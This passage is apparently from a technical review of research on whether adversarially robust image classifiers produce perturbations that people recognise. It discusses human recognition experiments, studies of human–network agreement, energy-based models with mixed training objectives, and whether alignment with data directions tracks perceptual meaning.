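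When perturbations of length 30 came from the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, viewers chose it about 60% of the time after a correction for inattentive answers, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations from the standard network did not make viewers more likely to choose the target category, and random perturbations of length up to 30 do not change what people report.

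The result did not depend much on the starting picture. Viewers chose the target category 55% of the time when the perturbation started from arbitrary internet pictures and 70% of the time when it started from uniform noise. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, changed little about how strongly the perturbations disrupted recognition.

A length of 30 is ten times the limit used in training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of 0.077 per value, or about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations in the 2018 pictures by Tsipras and colleagues are close to this size, and the result confirms with independent viewers that such images show recognisable features of the target class. It doesn't establish this for perturbations within the usual training limits.

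The network trained at a limit of 3 disrupted people's answers more effectively than the one trained at 1. It also disrupted them more than the one trained at 10 for perturbations of the same length. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* similarly reports a peak at intermediate robustness, using a diffusion model in place of viewers.

In one control, Gaziv and colleagues moved each photograph in a straight line towards a randomly chosen real photograph of the target category, with the same limits on the perturbation's length. This perturbation has a cosine of exactly 1 with the difference between the two photographs, yet viewers chose the target category no more often than they did for unaltered photographs.

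Two unrelated photographs with a pixel standard deviation of 0.25 lie about 137 apart, so a step of 30 from one towards the other covers only 22% of the distance, and the second animal appears only faintly over the first. The robust network's perturbation of the same length had more effect, presumably because it reshaped parts of the original animal. Perfect alignment with a data direction is therefore not enough to change what people see. It may still make the perturbation recognisable by itself, because an amplified difference between two photographs would show both animals.

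Class averages worked better when they were computed from the network's activations. For nine new animal categories, Gaziv and colleagues averaged the robust network's activations over 60 photographs of each category, then changed the starting picture until its activations approached that average. Viewers often reported the intended category, though less often than in the main experiment. The pixel changes that moved the activations toward the average depended on both the network and the starting picture, so they need not resemble a difference of mean images.

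### How far people and networks agree

Forced choices can exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Many of these images were synthetic patterns rather than photographs with small perturbations, but the available answers can also affect agreement in the averaging study, which used a list of 20 classes.

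People may recognise a network's perturbations but still classify images differently from the network. Reznik (2026) tested 17 robust networks on images designed to make other networks disagree, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. On average, the networks agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of the images, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%.

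Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training objective instead of the robustness. They used joint energy-based models, in which the logit of class $y$ also serves as the log-probability of the image and the class together, up to a constant. It therefore splits into two parts:

$$f_y(x)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)+\text{constant}.$$

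The first part classifies the image, and the second measures how probable the image is. A weight $\alpha$ balances the two, with 0 giving purely discriminative training and 1 purely generative training. The researchers trained 11 networks with the same architecture and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

| Human judgement | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Which regions help to recognise an object | 0.3 |
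| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Which distorted images people misclassify | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the class | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| How much people disagree about an image's label | 0.8 |

An intermediate mix was best on all six tasks. The failure at $\alpha=1$ is unsurprising for the tasks that involve classes, because purely generative training does not teach the network to tell classes apart. The advantage over $\alpha=0$ is more informative. But Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues, who partly reproduced the apparent advantages of generative models by blurring the input to discriminative ones. The preference for coarse patterns could therefore explain some of the human-likeness here too.

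The benchmark closest to testing whether gradients are recognisable compares maps of the regions that matter to the network with maps of the regions people clicked on. It measures which regions the network relies on, so it is little help in judging whether a gradient depicts anything recognisable.

Better generative training need not affect adversarial perturbations either. The term $\log p(x)$ is the same for every class, so changing it shifts all the logits equally, as described earlier. This could make a single-logit gradient look more like a real image without changing the class probabilities or the shortest perturbations. In practice, $\log p(x)$ and the class probabilities depend on the same weights, so the class probabilities may change too. For ImageNet, the networks received compressed codes from an autoencoder instead of pixels, so their input gradients are not directly comparable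 with the pixel gradients in other studies.

### Recognition and alignment on the same perturbations

None of these studies measured both human recognition and the cosine with a data direction for the same perturbations, and a direct test may not exist yet. Two other papers use perceptual terms without involving viewers, so their measures do not show what a person would recognise. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) calls a perturbation "semantically explainable" when it changes the regions a network relies on to classify its input. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* describes similarity to the score as a "useful proxy" for perceptual alignment.

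The edge measurements by Veerabadran and colleagues come closest to testing whether cosine similarity tracks what people see, because they relate a property of each perturbation to people's choices between the same images. But edge strength depends only on the perturbation, not on any data direction.

The averaging study would be the easiest to extend because it already has photographs, perturbations and human answers. When people recognise a frog in an averaged perturbation, its features usually lie where the frog is in the photograph. The cosine between the perturbation and the centred photograph is therefore probably well below zero. If people also identified the objects in the most strongly aligned perturbations most reliably, that would support the alignment hypothesis. But averaging also removes fine noise, so the comparison would have to hold spatial frequency constant.

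For robust networks, the evidence linking alignment with data directions to perceptual meaning comes from separate experiments. Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raises the share of the gradient in the tangent space, and Gaziv and colleagues found that it makes large perturbations recognisable to people. The experiments differ in their networks, images and perturbation sizes, and adversarial training could produce the two changes separately.

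A low cosine would not rule out recognition either. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) points out that there are countless ways to make an image look more like a given class. A perturbation can follow one of them and still have a cosine close to zero with another. Salvatore and colleagues generated recognisable deer and horses from robust networks, and these images had near-chance alignment with the principal components of real photographs.
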